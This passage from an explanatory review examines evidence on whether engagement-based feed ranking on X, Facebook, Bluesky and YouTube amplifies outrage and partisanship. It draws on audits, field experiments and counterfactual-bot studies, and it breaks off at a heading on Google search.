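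The raw counts make the losses look worse than they were, because the ranked feeds contained fewer accounts overall. The collected chronological feeds contained about 85 different accounts per person and the ranked ones about 47, so an average account would have lost 45% of its appearances. The *New York Times* and the Associated Press still lost more than average, at 59% and 77%. Nature Asia (2026) describes a later experiment on X by Germain Gauthier and colleagues, which also found that the algorithm demoted traditional news outlets and showed more posts by activists.

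Right-leaning accounts gained and left-leaning ones lost in the feeds of Democrats, Republicans and independents. A similar pattern had appeared under Twitter's previous owners. Ferenc Huszár and colleagues (2022), some of whom worked at Twitter, used a randomized experiment on about two million accounts to compare ranked and chronological feeds. They found that ranking amplified right-leaning politicians and news sources more than left-leaning ones, but saw no sign that it favored extreme groups. Their study concerned partisanship, so it can't show whether the amplified posts were angrier.

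Efstratiou and colleagues come closer to outrage. They had a language model label every tweet that stirred up controversy or conflict as "agitating". For the average right-leaning account, 30% of tweets were agitating, compared with 22% for left-leaning accounts and 12% for neutral ones. They then estimated how each trait of an account related to its gain or loss, holding the others constant:

- Accounts that posted more agitating tweets gained visibility.
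- Accounts that posted more political tweets lost it.
- Accounts that Musk had replied to or retweeted gained the most, reaching about 1.5 more of the 376 participants.
- Leaning right made no difference by itself, although leaning left still carried a penalty.

Agitation and politics had opposite effects, even though agitating accounts also tended to be political. Ranking seems to have favored conflict and held back political content without it. A post such as "Council publishes its draft budget" would have been at a disadvantage both because it is political and because it lacks conflict.

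This is a regression on 2,667 accounts, not an experiment, so Musk's attention may partly have resulted from the accounts' visibility. He may have replied to them because his own ranked feed showed them to him. The labels are also rough, since the model's agreement with one researcher on 200 tweets was decent but far from perfect.

### Strangers' posts and other complications

Twitter's ranked feed differed from its chronological feed in which posts it could show, as well as in their order. In 2023, only about half of the ranked feed's candidate posts came from accounts the user followed, according to *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026). The chronological feed showed posts from other accounts only when a followed account had reposted them.

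Suppose that 10% of posts from followed accounts are angry. The ranker fills half of the feed with posts from these accounts and moves angry ones up, so that 14% of the posts in that half are angry. It fills the other half with strangers' posts, 30% of which are angry. The whole feed is then 22% angry, 12 points more than a chronological feed of followed accounts. Only 2 of those points come from reordering posts from followed accounts, and the other 10 come from adding strangers' posts. In this example, a platform could lower the angry share from 22% to 14% by limiting the feed to followed accounts, while still ranking posts by engagement.

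The 2023 results don't show the real split. Efstratiou and colleagues cite an audit that ran 120 automated accounts on X during the 2024 election and found that right-leaning accounts benefited most among posts from outside a user's network. Strangers' posts therefore probably contributed at least to the political skew.

Comparing two feeds on one day also misses slower effects, most of which would make the measured gap too small. If a ranked feed shows someone a furious commentator in January and the person follows the account, the commentator's posts appear in both feeds by February. The gap is therefore what ranking added that day, after years of influencing whom people followed and what they wrote. The comparison also provides little evidence about lasting attitudes, since participants rated their feelings right after reading.

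### Ranking compared with people's values

In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) avoided the problem of strangers by looking only at posts from accounts that users followed. They examined which of those posts reached the ranked feed, although Stanford University described the study as a comparison of two feeds. They recruited 715 American X users in September and October 2024, matching national quotas for ethnicity, gender and party.

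The participants filled in a questionnaire about 19 basic values, such as caring, tradition and achievement, from a widely used theory by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. A language model labeled the values each post expressed. For each person, the researchers ordered the values by personal importance and by how much the feed's ranking promoted them, then measured how well the two orders agreed. A score of 1 means identical orders, 0 no relation and −1 opposite orders.

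| | Democrats | Republicans | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values in posts by followed accounts | | | 0.30 |
| Values that ranking promoted | −0.23 | −0.04 | −0.15 |
| Values in posts people liked | 0.25 | 0.22 | |
| Values in posts people reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 | |
| Values in posts people replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 | |

People followed accounts that broadly shared their values, and ranking then favored the posts that fit those values less well. It promoted posts about security, tradition and obeying rules, and demoted posts about caring and dependability. In a replication, the score for Republicans was slightly positive (0.04) and the score for Democrats was still negative (−0.20).

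Replies are the likely cause. People liked and reposted what they agreed with, but replied to posts that had little to do with their values. Replies were only 6.8% of recorded engagement, but the formula weighted them heavily. Epstein and colleagues suggest a loop in which a Democrat argues with a conservative post, and the system counts the reply as interest and shows them more such posts.

The loop is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. The recorded engagement consists of 961 actions by 149 people, and only about 65 of those actions are replies. The researchers call for a causal test. Stanford University also overstates the finding in its summary when it says users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with, since that doesn't hold for likes or reposts.

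The study also did not measure outrage, despite the university's headline about feeds that "amplify outrage". A furious post about border security expresses much the same value as a calm one. Milli's data show that ranking promoted anger, and Epstein's show that it promoted posts further from people's values, but neither dataset shows that the angry posts were the ones further from people's values.

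### Feeds that rank by something else

If engagement misrepresents what people care about, a platform could ask them. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2026) reordered people's own X feeds by the values they considered important, in experiments with 141 and 250 participants. In one experiment, participants set sliders for 19 values and watched their feed change.

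The new order was almost unrelated to X's. Across 188 feeds, the average correlation between the two orders was 0.06, so about 53% of pairs of posts were in the same order in both, compared with the 50% expected from shuffling. The low correlation is weak evidence against engagement ranking, because sorting posts alphabetically would also give a correlation near zero. Whether people notice the difference matters more. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues found that participants could pick out the feed that reflected their choices 72.6% of the time when they had chosen one value and 61.5% of the time when they had chosen several. Guessing would give 50%, so the feeds were recognizable, but not strikingly so.

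A feed ranked by values isn't necessarily calm either, since someone who cares deeply about justice may see a steady stream of posts about injustice. Epstein told 404 Media that "value echo chambers" were a real danger (*X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds*, 2026). That concern is consistent with the narrower politics of Milli's simulated feed.

People may also choose news differently when they choose it for somebody else. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia, 2026), 20 Americans aged 19 to 24 built news feeds for an imaginary person. Their feeds contained more reliable sources than a reference feed built to maximize engagement, and the participants found their own feeds more satisfying. They balanced reliability against what the imaginary person would find relevant and entertaining.

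All 20 participants had said they wanted high-quality news but engaged with unreliable sources in a mock feed. The researchers excluded people without such a gap, so the study can't show how common it is among young adults. However, only 4 of the 38 people who otherwise qualified had no gap, which hints that the gap may be common. Source quality is also a poor measure of outrage, since a reliable newspaper can publish an infuriating investigation.

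*Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* suggests why platforms might hesitate to switch. In its experiment, one algorithm recommended what people wanted and another recommended what they wished they wanted. People were more likely to choose the first algorithm's recommendations and enjoyed them more, but they felt their time was less well spent and were less willing to pay for the service or use it again. If they acted on those intentions, a platform that compared the two algorithms by a week of clicks would keep the one that was worse for its business.

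### Are replies thoughtful or angry?

Unlike Epstein, who treats replies as the problem, Li and Gao treat them as part of the solution in their study of why posts from unreliable sources spread on X. They divide engagement into fast reactions (likes and reposts) and slow ones (replies and quotes), and regard the slow ones as signs of thought.

They object that a weighted sum lets one kind of engagement make up for the other. Under the 2023 weights, a post with a 27% chance of a like and no chance of a reply scores 0.5 × 0.27 = 0.135. A post with no chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply gets the same score, 13.5 × 0.01 = 0.135. Posts that linked to unreliable sites drew relatively few replies, 33% of their engagement compared with 46% for mainstream sources, so they depended more on likes and reposts for their scores.

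Li and Gao rebuilt the ranking system in a simulation calibrated on 40 million tweets from the 2024 election. Halving the weight on replies did not shift exposure away from unreliable sources, but a "gate" that held back posts with too few predicted replies and quotes did, without reducing total engagement.

In the paper's data, tweets linking to unreliable sites received on average about a third as many views as tweets linking to mainstream ones, although the title suggests that misinformation outran the truth on X. The simulation shows only that a different rule would reduce the unreliable sources' exposure further. It also assumes that people's behavior stays the same, so it doesn't account for people learning to write posts that get around the new rule.

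The same gate that reduces misinformation could easily increase outrage. An accusation that provokes 500 furious replies would pass it, while a wedding photograph with 500 likes might not. The effect on outrage depends on what people write in their replies, but the simulation only counts replies.

### X's formula since 2023

X has rebuilt its ranking system since Milli's participants rated their tweets. Musk says it has been purely AI-driven since November 2025, Social Media Today reports. According to heise online's *X Releases Timeline Algorithm*, code that X released in January 2026 uses a model based on Grok, the company's chatbot, to predict reactions from each user's history of actions such as likes, replies and blocks. The last step is still a weighted sum, but X has changed the weights that probably mattered most for anger.

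By August 2026, the weight on a reply had fallen from 13.5 to 5, while a like still counted 0.5. For posts by someone who follows the user back, a reply counts 20, according to *X published the real rules of reach* (2026), a marketing agency's guide to the code. In an invented example, a stranger's accusation has a 2% chance of a like and a 2% chance of a reply, while a friend's holiday photo has a 10% chance of a like and a 0.5% chance of a reply.

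| | Stranger's accusation | Friend's photo |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 weights | 0.28 | 0.12 |
| August 2026, without the bonus for friends | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| August 2026, with the bonus | 0.11 | 0.15 |

The lower reply weight narrows the gap, but the accusation falls behind only because of the bonus. X also cuts the scores of posts from unfollowed accounts by a quarter, which would lower the accusation's rank further. But the bonus applies to angry friends too. A reply to a friend's rant now counts for more than it did in 2023, so users whose friends argue about politics might see more outrage.

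Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, publicly confirmed that angry replies had caused people to see more ragebait (posts designed to provoke). In a post quoted by 404 Media, he said that X gave the reply prediction a "15x boost" for friends' posts in July 2026 and that ragebait fell by an order of magnitude. If this is right, one setting accounted for most of the ragebait in the feed, which would be strong evidence that the ranking formula matters. But X hasn't published the measurements or defined ragebait. The size of the boost is also unclear, because the published code adds 15 to the weight, which makes a friend's reply worth four times as much as a stranger's rather than fifteen.

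X made other changes at the same time, so even a real drop would be hard to attribute to the bonus. *X's algorithm will finally prioritize replies from people you already follow* (Moon, 2026) reports that X began to favor those replies in comment sections. X also fixed a fault that may have pushed unfollowed accounts into the main feed, according to MediaPost's *X* (2026). In November it added labels for posts that fish for replies. Mick reads the code as giving such posts no credit for predicted replies, but couldn't confirm that the rule is active.

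The 2023 results therefore don't measure X today. Its ranking may well still favor anger, because the system still rewards predicted replies and people still reply in anger, but the figure of ten extra angry tweets per hundred political ones came from a formula that X no longer uses. No published audit seems to have repeated Milli's comparison since the summer of 2026. The results apply even less well to Facebook or YouTube, which use different weights and where people behave differently. They are still good evidence that an engagement formula can show people more anger than the accounts they follow supply, and that X's earlier formula did.

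## Field experiments that change people's feeds

To learn how a feed's ranking affects people over weeks, researchers randomly assign people different feeds and compare the groups later. Comparing two feeds at one moment shows only what the ranking selects that day. If the groups were alike at the start, any later difference too large to be chance must come from the feeds.

These experiments measure outrage less directly than the paired-feed audit of Twitter did. Most measure incivility, toxicity or partisan hostility, and their main outcome is usually affective polarization, or how much more warmly people feel toward their own party than toward the other. Someone can read furious posts for months without liking the other party any less, so a feed could become much angrier even if an experiment finds no effect on polarization.

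### Facebook and Instagram in the 2020 election

The best-known experiments took place on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 presidential election, in a partnership between academics and Meta, which owns both platforms. From late September to late December, Andrew Guess and colleagues studied about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users who had agreed to take part. They gave a randomly chosen group on each platform a chronological feed and left the rest with the normal ranking.

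*Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023), an announcement from Guess's school, Princeton SPIA, reports that people with the chronological feed spent substantially less time on the platforms. Some of that time went to other apps. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) mentions TikTok and YouTube, while Michigan Public (2023) reports that Facebook users moved to Instagram, so Meta kept some of that time.

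On Facebook, the chronological feed reduced the share of uncivil content by almost half. The difference in the total amount of uncivil content people saw must have been larger, because those with the ranked feed also spent more time on Facebook. Incivility only partly overlaps with outrage, for the same reasons that toxicity does, but this is a large effect. On Instagram, the change in uncivil content wasn't statistically significant.

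Facebook's chronological feed contained about 15% more political content than its ranked feed, and the share of content from untrustworthy sources was more than two-thirds higher. Facebook's ranking therefore reduced political content while promoting incivility. Efstratiou and colleagues found a similar pattern on Twitter, where agitating accounts became more visible and political accounts less so.

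Although they saw more politics, people with the chronological feed posted less about it, liked less political content and mentioned politicians less often. They may have had less to get upset about, or they may have done less of everything because they spent less time on the platform. Edelson, a New York University researcher who wasn't involved in the research, told Michigan Public that "when it comes to politics, the algorithm is biased towards the extremes".

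After three months, the two groups did not differ significantly in affective polarization, issue positions, political knowledge or voter turnout. Other experiments in the same project had similar results. One removed all reshared posts from people's Facebook feeds, which reduced the political news they saw and their knowledge of current events, but not their polarization. Another cut posts from politically like-minded sources by about a third, which also reduced uncivil content but had no detectable effect on eight measures of attitudes.

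Iyer lists several explanations the researchers considered. Three months may be too short. Political news is a small part of what people see on Facebook, and the political news they see there is a small part of everything they hear about an election. The chronological group also still read posts by friends who were using ranked feeds.

### Facebook's emergency changes

After the election, while this experiment was running, Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to Facebook's feed ranking to limit false claims of voter fraud. Guess and colleagues did not report these changes. *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, 2024) argues that readers may therefore have drawn the wrong conclusion about Facebook's normal ranking.

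A separate Meta dataset shows how often people viewed links to news sites that an independent rating service considered trustworthy or untrustworthy. Untrustworthy sites' share of these views was about 24% lower between November 3, 2020 and March 8, 2021 than in the surrounding months.

Guess and colleagues reported that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the ranked feed than in the chronological one, or about 59 untrustworthy posts for every 100 in a chronological feed of the same length. By a rough calculation, the normal ranking would have shown about 78 if the emergency changes removed 24% of them. Ranking would still have reduced untrustworthy content, but by 22% instead of 41%.

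Even this correction may be too large, because the drop began almost six weeks into the experiment. Bagchi and colleagues also had no comparison group, so they can't separate the effect of the emergency changes from the effects of everything else that happened after the election. They note that the two studies define untrustworthy content differently, and that a surge of election rumors could have distorted their estimate.

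Meta replied that it had been open with the researchers about what it was doing during the study. The company and its academic partners also said Meta had no control over the paper's conclusions, according to a news report quoted in Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*. The journal *Science* decided against a correction. Guess and colleagues had written in the paper that a different ranking system might have given different results, but readers couldn't have known from this that the system changed halfway through. Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, called the studies rigorous but said Meta had set the agenda in ways that affected the researchers' independence.

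The dispute is about untrustworthy news, so it doesn't undermine the finding on incivility. If the emergency changes also removed uncivil posts, Facebook's normal ranking would have added more incivility than the experiment shows.

### Turning X's ranking on and off

Nearly everyone in the Facebook experiment had used a ranked feed for years, so the experiment tested the effect of taking that feed away, not of giving it to people who don't have it. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, tested both at once, without X's cooperation. They could do this because X lets users choose between the ranked "For you" feed and the chronological "Following" feed. In the summer of 2023, 76% of their participants were using the ranked feed and 24% the chronological one.

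The survey company YouGov recruited American adults who used X at least several times a month. The researchers assigned each person to one of the two feeds at random and paid $2.50 to those who kept to it for about seven weeks and answered a second survey. In the end, 4,965 people did so:

| Feed before the experiment | Stayed on it | Switched |
|---|---|---|
| Chronological | 626 | 580 |
| Ranked | 1,918 | 1,841 |

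The difference between the two groups in the first row is the effect of turning ranking on, and the difference in the second row is the effect of turning it off. The next table shows both effects in percentage points.

| Outcome | Turning ranking on | Turning ranking off |
|---|---|---|
| Uses X at least as much as before | +5.2 | −1.6 |
| Shares Republican policy priorities | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Considers the criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
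| Lacks a positive view of Ukraine's president | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Follows any conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |
| Follows any political activist | +2.3 | −0.7 |

Every effect of turning ranking on is statistically significant except the last, which narrowly misses. No effect of turning it off is.

The policy priorities score measures how closely a person's priorities match those of Republicans, such as inflation, immigration and crime. It moves in steps of a third, so an average rise of 4.7 points is equivalent to about one person in seven swapping a single priority. The shift seems to come from Republicans and independents. Democrats' views hardly changed, although the sample was too small to test this reliably.

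Neither switch affected affective polarization or which party people identified with. X's ranking seems to have changed opinions about current issues without making people like the other party less.

On an index of all the political questions, turning ranking on moved people 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction, while turning it off moved them 0.02. A shortage of participants doesn't explain the lack of an effect from turning ranking off, since that comparison had three times as many people. Its margin of error, implied by the reported statistics, was about 0.04, so a reversal of 0.12 would have been easy to see.

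Gauthier and colleagues asked participants to run a browser extension that saved the first 100 posts in both their ranked and chronological feeds. Posts in the ranked feed had far more reactions, averaging 722 comments against 145 in the chronological feed. The ranked feed contained more posts by political activists (27% against 22%) and entertainment accounts (52% against 42%), and fewer than half as many by news outlets (11% against 27%). X's ranking slightly increased the share of political posts, to about 50% from 47% in the chronological feed, whereas Facebook's had reduced it.

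Activists probably accuse people more often than news agencies do, so replacing news agencies' posts with activists' posts would tend to raise outrage. Nobody scored these posts for anger, so the study can't show by how much.

### Why turning ranking off changed so little

Gauthier and colleagues think the two switches had different effects because the ranked feed had changed whom people follow. The ranked feed shows users posts from conservative activists they had never followed, and some users then follow them. When ranking is turned off, those users still follow the activists and keep seeing their posts.

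Part of the evidence comes from the accounts that 2,387 participants followed after the experiment. People who had switched to the ranked feed followed more conservative activists than those who had stayed on the chronological one, but they did not follow a greater number of liberal accounts or news outlets. People who had switched ranking off did not change the types of accounts they followed, so they had not dropped the activists they already followed.

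The researchers also checked whether the new follows changed what people would see without ranking. They compared the chronological feeds of people who had switched to ranking with those of people who hadn't. After seven weeks, the share of posts by conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher in the first group's feeds, an increase of 60%. There had been no such difference before the experiment. The effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 16 points, because only 599 people ran the extension at the end and probably only about a quarter of them had started on the chronological feed.

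This explanation fits the results, but the experiment tested only part of it. No participant had ranking turned on and then off again. The claim that people keep the opinions they acquired from a ranked feed is inferred from a different group, who had been using one for years. A more direct test would move people from a chronological feed to a ranked one and back, then survey them again some months later. The University of St.Gallen, one of the authors' universities, states in its announcement, *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* (2026), that continued following "explains" the asymmetry, while the paper says only that it helps to explain it.

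The two groups may also have differed from the start. X makes the ranked feed the default, so users on the chronological feed had chosen it. They were slightly older, better educated and more interested in hard news. Gauthier and colleagues reweighted the groups to match on these traits and got the same results, but they couldn't adjust for personality. Belén Laspra, one of four outside experts quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), considers this a real limitation. For example, people who like to control what they see might also pay closer attention to a new feed and react more strongly to it.

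All four experts thought the study was rigorous, and most of their reservations were about how far its results generalize. Walter Quattrociocchi argued that the algorithm promoted whatever was engaging, which at that time happened to be conservative content, so the shift in opinion was a by-product of competition for attention. In another country, the same algorithm might push opinion the other way. Celia Díaz Catalán pointed out that the participants already used X frequently, so the results don't show how ranking would affect a newcomer. Ramón Salaverría added that a seven-week study can't show the effects of years of exposure.

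Quitting Facebook for a few weeks in 2018 reduced people's political polarization, as Gauthier and colleagues note, while losing only the ranked feed in 2020 did not. Follow lists could explain the difference if they preserve the influence of ranking, because someone who quits stops seeing both the ranked feed and the accounts that ranking introduced. But that person also stops seeing everything else on Facebook, so the comparison is weak evidence for this explanation.

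### Three feeds on Bluesky

William Brady and colleagues measured outrage directly in an experiment on Bluesky, a social network that lets outsiders build feeds for its users. Because they built the feeds, they knew their exact ranking formula, unlike most researchers. They recruited 2,000 American users who identified as Democrats or Republicans and gave each one of three feeds for the eight weeks around the 2024 election. The first ranked posts by predicted engagement, to imitate platforms like X and Facebook. The second was chronological. The third, a "diversified extremity" feed, reduced the influence of extreme users, partly by ranking posts lower if they came from people who post constantly.

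The researchers analyzed about 20 million posts. Northwestern University's *'Diversifying' social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* reports that the engagement-based feed increased moral outrage and political content by roughly 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it, compared with the chronological feed. It doesn't give separate figures for outrage and political content. Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026) reports that the engagement-based feed increased political posts by 57.3% after the election, so the 80% presumably refers to moral outrage.

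These are relative increases. If 5 of every 100 posts in the chronological feed expressed moral outrage, an 80% increase would bring that to 9 of every 100.

The participants hardly ever interacted with toxic posts or with posts that appealed to morality, emotion or group identity, and the engagement-based feed did not make them do so more often. It also didn't significantly change how much they posted, liked or shared. An engagement ranker can show people posts they don't react to because it makes predictions from other people's behavior as well as their own. If a few users reply to every furious post and everyone else scrolls past, those posts still collect many replies, and the ranker may show them to everyone. Part of the outrage in a person's feed may therefore reflect the preferences of a small, active minority.

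Users of the engagement-based feed also thought that their network was more hostile to the other party than users of the chronological feed did. They were worse at judging how acceptable other people found toxic posts. Kellogg Insight reports that they underestimated other people's tolerance of such posts, but a quotation from Brady in the Northwestern University announcement suggests that they overestimated it. Kellogg's version is more likely to be right, because both accounts describe the result as unexpected, and the researchers had expected toxic feeds to make toxicity seem normal.

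Users of the diversified feed saw less toxic and outraged content than users of the engagement-based one, and after the election they said they enjoyed Bluesky more. It isn't clear how the feed reduced toxicity. According to Kellogg Insight, it reduced the influence of extreme users without judging content, which would make the drop in toxicity a side effect. But according to Northwestern's announcement, the algorithm also made toxic posts less likely to appear and constructive ones more likely, in which case the drop was intended.

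Bluesky's users lean left, and the engagement formula was modeled on those of large platforms but used its own weights. The result shows that this type of formula can add a lot of outrage in an ordinary network, but it doesn't show how much outrage the formulas on X or Facebook add.

### Moving hostile posts up or down

The experiments so far compared whole feeds that differed in many ways at once. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues changed only one kind of post in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), which appeared in *Science* in 2025. In the summer of 2024, 1,256 American X users installed a browser extension that reordered their ranked feed before they saw it.

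A language model checked every political post for eight attitudes, including hostility to the other party, support for political violence and opposition to cooperation between the parties. The extension counted a post as hostile if it expressed at least four of them. About 11% of the posts people normally saw met this standard. After three days without changes, the extension moved hostile posts far down the feed in one experiment and added extra ones from other participants' feeds in the other. Each experiment had a control group with an unchanged feed. A short survey appeared in the feed at most a few times a day.

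| Effect compared with an unchanged feed | Hostile posts moved down | Hostile posts added |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure to hostile posts | −91% | +23% |
| Anger while scrolling (0 to 100) | −5.1 | +5.1 |
| Sadness while scrolling (0 to 100) | −3.7 | +4.4 |
| Warmth toward the other party afterward (0 to 100) | +2.1 | −2.5 |

This is the clearest evidence that hostile posts make people angry, since only the posts changed. Three-quarters of the participants noticed no effect on their experience, so they probably weren't just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. But the anger didn't last. In a final survey about the previous week, the groups reported similar emotions. Warmth toward the other party still differed the day after the experiment, but nobody knows whether it differed a month later.

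The two experiments changed people's feelings by similar amounts in opposite directions, although the first moved an average of 85 hostile posts per person per day out of the way and the second added only 11. If every post had the same effect, the first should have changed feelings several times as much. Perhaps each further hostile post matters less than the one before, or the added posts were worse than the ones people usually saw. The estimates are also imprecise, since the true gain in warmth could be anywhere from 0.2 to 4.1 degrees.

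Neither change significantly affected how long people used X or how often they liked and reposted. Political posts got more engagement than non-political ones, but hostile political posts got no more than other political posts. If this holds in general, a formula that optimizes for engagement would favor political posts, but not hostile ones over other political ones. That is hard to reconcile with the extra hostility that *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* found in Twitter's ranked feed, though the two studies defined hostility differently and X had changed its formula in between.

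### Five other rankings for six months

Ten days might be too short for people to get used to a new feed. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, changed people's feeds for up to six months, from September 2024 to February 2025, on Facebook, Reddit and X at the same time. They randomly gave 9,386 people either the platforms' normal ranking or one of five alternatives:

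- One moved up posts and comments that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning.
- One did the same and also moved down insults, attacks on people's identity and moral outrage.
- One replaced some political posts with posts that contradicted stereotypes about Democrats and Republicans.
- One replaced political posts with political posts that a language model expected both parties to value.
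- One added news from 95 credible outlets across the political spectrum.

Together, the five rankings reduced the gap between how warmly people felt toward their own party and toward the other one by about 1.5 degrees on a 100-degree scale. The ranking that demoted outrage and the one that added news had the largest effects, and only those two effects were statistically significant on their own. Promoting constructive posts alone had no significant effect, but the difference between that ranking and the one that demoted outrage was too small to rule out chance, so the results don't establish that demoting outrage made the difference.

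People who saw the new rankings spent 0.37 minutes less per day on Facebook and 0.2 minutes less on Reddit, but 0.32 minutes more on X. The Facebook result is consistent with Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues' finding that hiding toxic posts made people leave sooner. The X result suggests that X's own ranking wasn't maximizing time spent, at least on desktop computers. A platform in that position could make its feed less hostile without losing viewing time.

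However, people reported slightly worse experiences with the new rankings. Most of this difference came from the rankings that added news or challenged stereotypes, not from the one that demoted outrage. Stray and colleagues suggest that bad news upsets people, or that the new posts pushed out ones that people valued. On Bluesky, users of the calmer feed enjoyed the platform more, so it probably matters what replaces the outrage.

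These effects are small, and seven of the ten main outcomes didn't change significantly, including well-being, empathy for the other side and knowledge of the news. Stray and colleagues could only alter feeds on desktop computers, while most people mainly use social media on their phones, so changing someone's whole feed would probably have a larger effect. Many people also dropped out, and the final survey got only 3,739 responses, though those who left resembled those who stayed.

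### What remains after ranking is off

The findings on following make it harder to measure what ranking adds, because accounts that people find through a ranked feed also change their chronological feed. For example, a hypothetical user joins a platform and follows 100 accounts that each post once a day, 10 of them angry. The user's chronological feed is 10% angry, and the ranked feed, which also shows strangers' posts, is 20% angry. Over the next two years, the user follows 20 more angry accounts found through the ranked feed. The chronological feed is now 25% angry (30 posts of 120), and the ranked feed is perhaps 35% angry.

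| | Angry share of the feed |
|---|---|
| Ranked feed after two years | 35% |
| Same user, ranking just turned off | 25% |
| Same user, if ranking had never existed | 10% |

An experiment that turns ranking off at this point measures a difference of 10 percentage points, but ranking has changed this person's feed by 25 points. The paired-feed audits miss the same part of the effect.

The user might have found some of those accounts anyway, through friends or television. If they would have found half of the 20 without ranking, about 18% of the posts in a feed that had never been ranked would be angry (20 of 110), and ranking would account for 17 percentage points. This is still more than the experiment detects. Turning ranking off gives the right answer only if the user would have found all 20 accounts anyway.

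Experiments that turn ranking off can also overstate its effect. A ranked feed hides most posts from the accounts people follow, so they may follow hundreds and then find a chronological feed unbearable because it shows them everything. This could explain part of the drop in time people spent on Facebook when ranking was turned off in 2020. People who had chosen their accounts with a chronological feed in mind might have stayed longer.

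Each of these experiments also changed the feeds of a few thousand people and left everyone else's unchanged. Stray and colleagues expect that changing the ranking for a whole platform would have a larger effect, because users who became less hostile would then share less hostile posts. This is plausible, but none of the experiments could test it.

It is still uncertain how much the follow list matters in practice. In the X experiment, 8.0% of the people who stayed on the chronological feed followed a conservative account afterward, compared with 11.7% of those who switched to the ranked one. Over seven weeks, ranking led about 4 more people in 100 to follow such an account. Most of the others scrolled past the same kinds of accounts without following any. It would take a much longer experiment to establish whether that number keeps growing over years of use or levels off once the few interested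 people have found what they like.

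## Dividing responsibility between users and algorithms

The field experiments kept the same users and changed their feeds. To separate the user's influence on what they see from the algorithm's, researchers have also replaced users with bots, compared what a website shows with what people click, and simulated entire platforms. Most of these studies measure partisanship rather than outrage, so their results apply to outrage only by analogy.

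### Bots that copy a real viewer

For several years, two kinds of research on YouTube seemed to contradict each other. When bots or volunteers followed the site's recommendations, they got ideologically biased recommendations. But records of what real viewers watched showed no increase in radical viewing over time, on average, and what people watched on YouTube closely matched what they looked at elsewhere on the web.

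*The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems* (Horta Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West, 2023) uses a simulation to show how both findings can be true. Extreme videos appeal to few people. A bot that follows recommendations blindly can end up watching them, but most real users choose something they like better, and the system may then recommend extreme videos to them less often. An audit that ignores users' tastes can therefore exaggerate how often people watch such videos.

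Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2024), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube’s recommender system using counterfactual bots*, gave their bots the tastes of real people. From a panel of 87,988 American desktop users, they picked 125 viewing histories. They deliberately included many heavy viewers of far-right channels, although only about 1% of all histories were of this kind. For each history, the experiment had four steps:

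1. Four bots, logged in to separate accounts, watch the same 60 videos that the person watched, so YouTube has the same information about all of them.
2. One bot, the control, continues with the next 60 videos the person watched.
3. The other three ignore the person's later choices and follow a rule. One plays the top video in the sidebar, one plays a random sidebar video, and one plays a random video from the homepage.
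4. The researchers compare how partisan the videos were.

The bots that followed recommendations watched videos that were less partisan than those the control watched. The estimated gap was 0.029 for the top sidebar video, 0.016 for random sidebar videos and 0.047 for the homepage, on a scale where one standard deviation is 0.08. The gap was small for centrist viewers and grew with the amount of far-right content in a person's history. An additional experiment with far-left viewers had similar results.

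Another experiment tested whether YouTube keeps recommending partisan videos to people who have lost interest in them. Bots with a far-right viewing history switched to watching the videos in a centrist viewer's history. Far-right videos practically disappeared from the sidebar after 30 to 40 videos, but a few were still on the homepage after 90.

Hosseinmardi and colleagues conclude that people's own preferences mostly determine what they watch and that recommendations, if anything, moderate it. This is good evidence that YouTube's recommendations in early 2023 weren't, on average, leading heavy partisans to more partisan content than they were already choosing. But the control bot replays what people watched on YouTube, where they had already been choosing from recommended videos, so it doesn't show what they would have watched without recommendations.

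A hypothetical example shows why the choice of comparison matters. Without recommendations, a certain viewer would search for videos, and 10% of those watched would be far-right. YouTube's sidebar is 20% far-right, and the viewer picks those videos so often that they make up 50% of the total. A bot that clicks at random in the same sidebar watches only 20%, which makes the viewer look like the problem. But the sidebar has also helped raise the viewer's far-right share from 10% to 50%. Both comparisons are correct, but the experiment makes only the one with the bot.

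YouTube also changed its algorithm in 2019 and claimed to have cut viewing of "borderline" content by 50 to 70%, so the results can't rule out harmful effects from the earlier version. The bots fit months of viewing into two or three days, which may have affected the recommendations. Most importantly for outrage, the study gave every video its channel's partisanship score. A calm interview and a furious monologue on the same channel count as equally partisan, and a channel full of angry videos about celebrities might count as centrist, so a bot's recommendations could move toward the political center while containing more outrage.

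Researchers can also let real people choose and vary only what the system offers them. In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, participants watched or skipped a first video and then picked the next from four options, for up to five videos. One version of the system offered mostly videos from the same political side as the last one, and the other offered two from each side. This design keeps the interaction between user and system that the bots remove, since each choice affects the next set of options. The effects on attitudes were limited, which is not surprising for such a short session.

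### What Google shows and what people click

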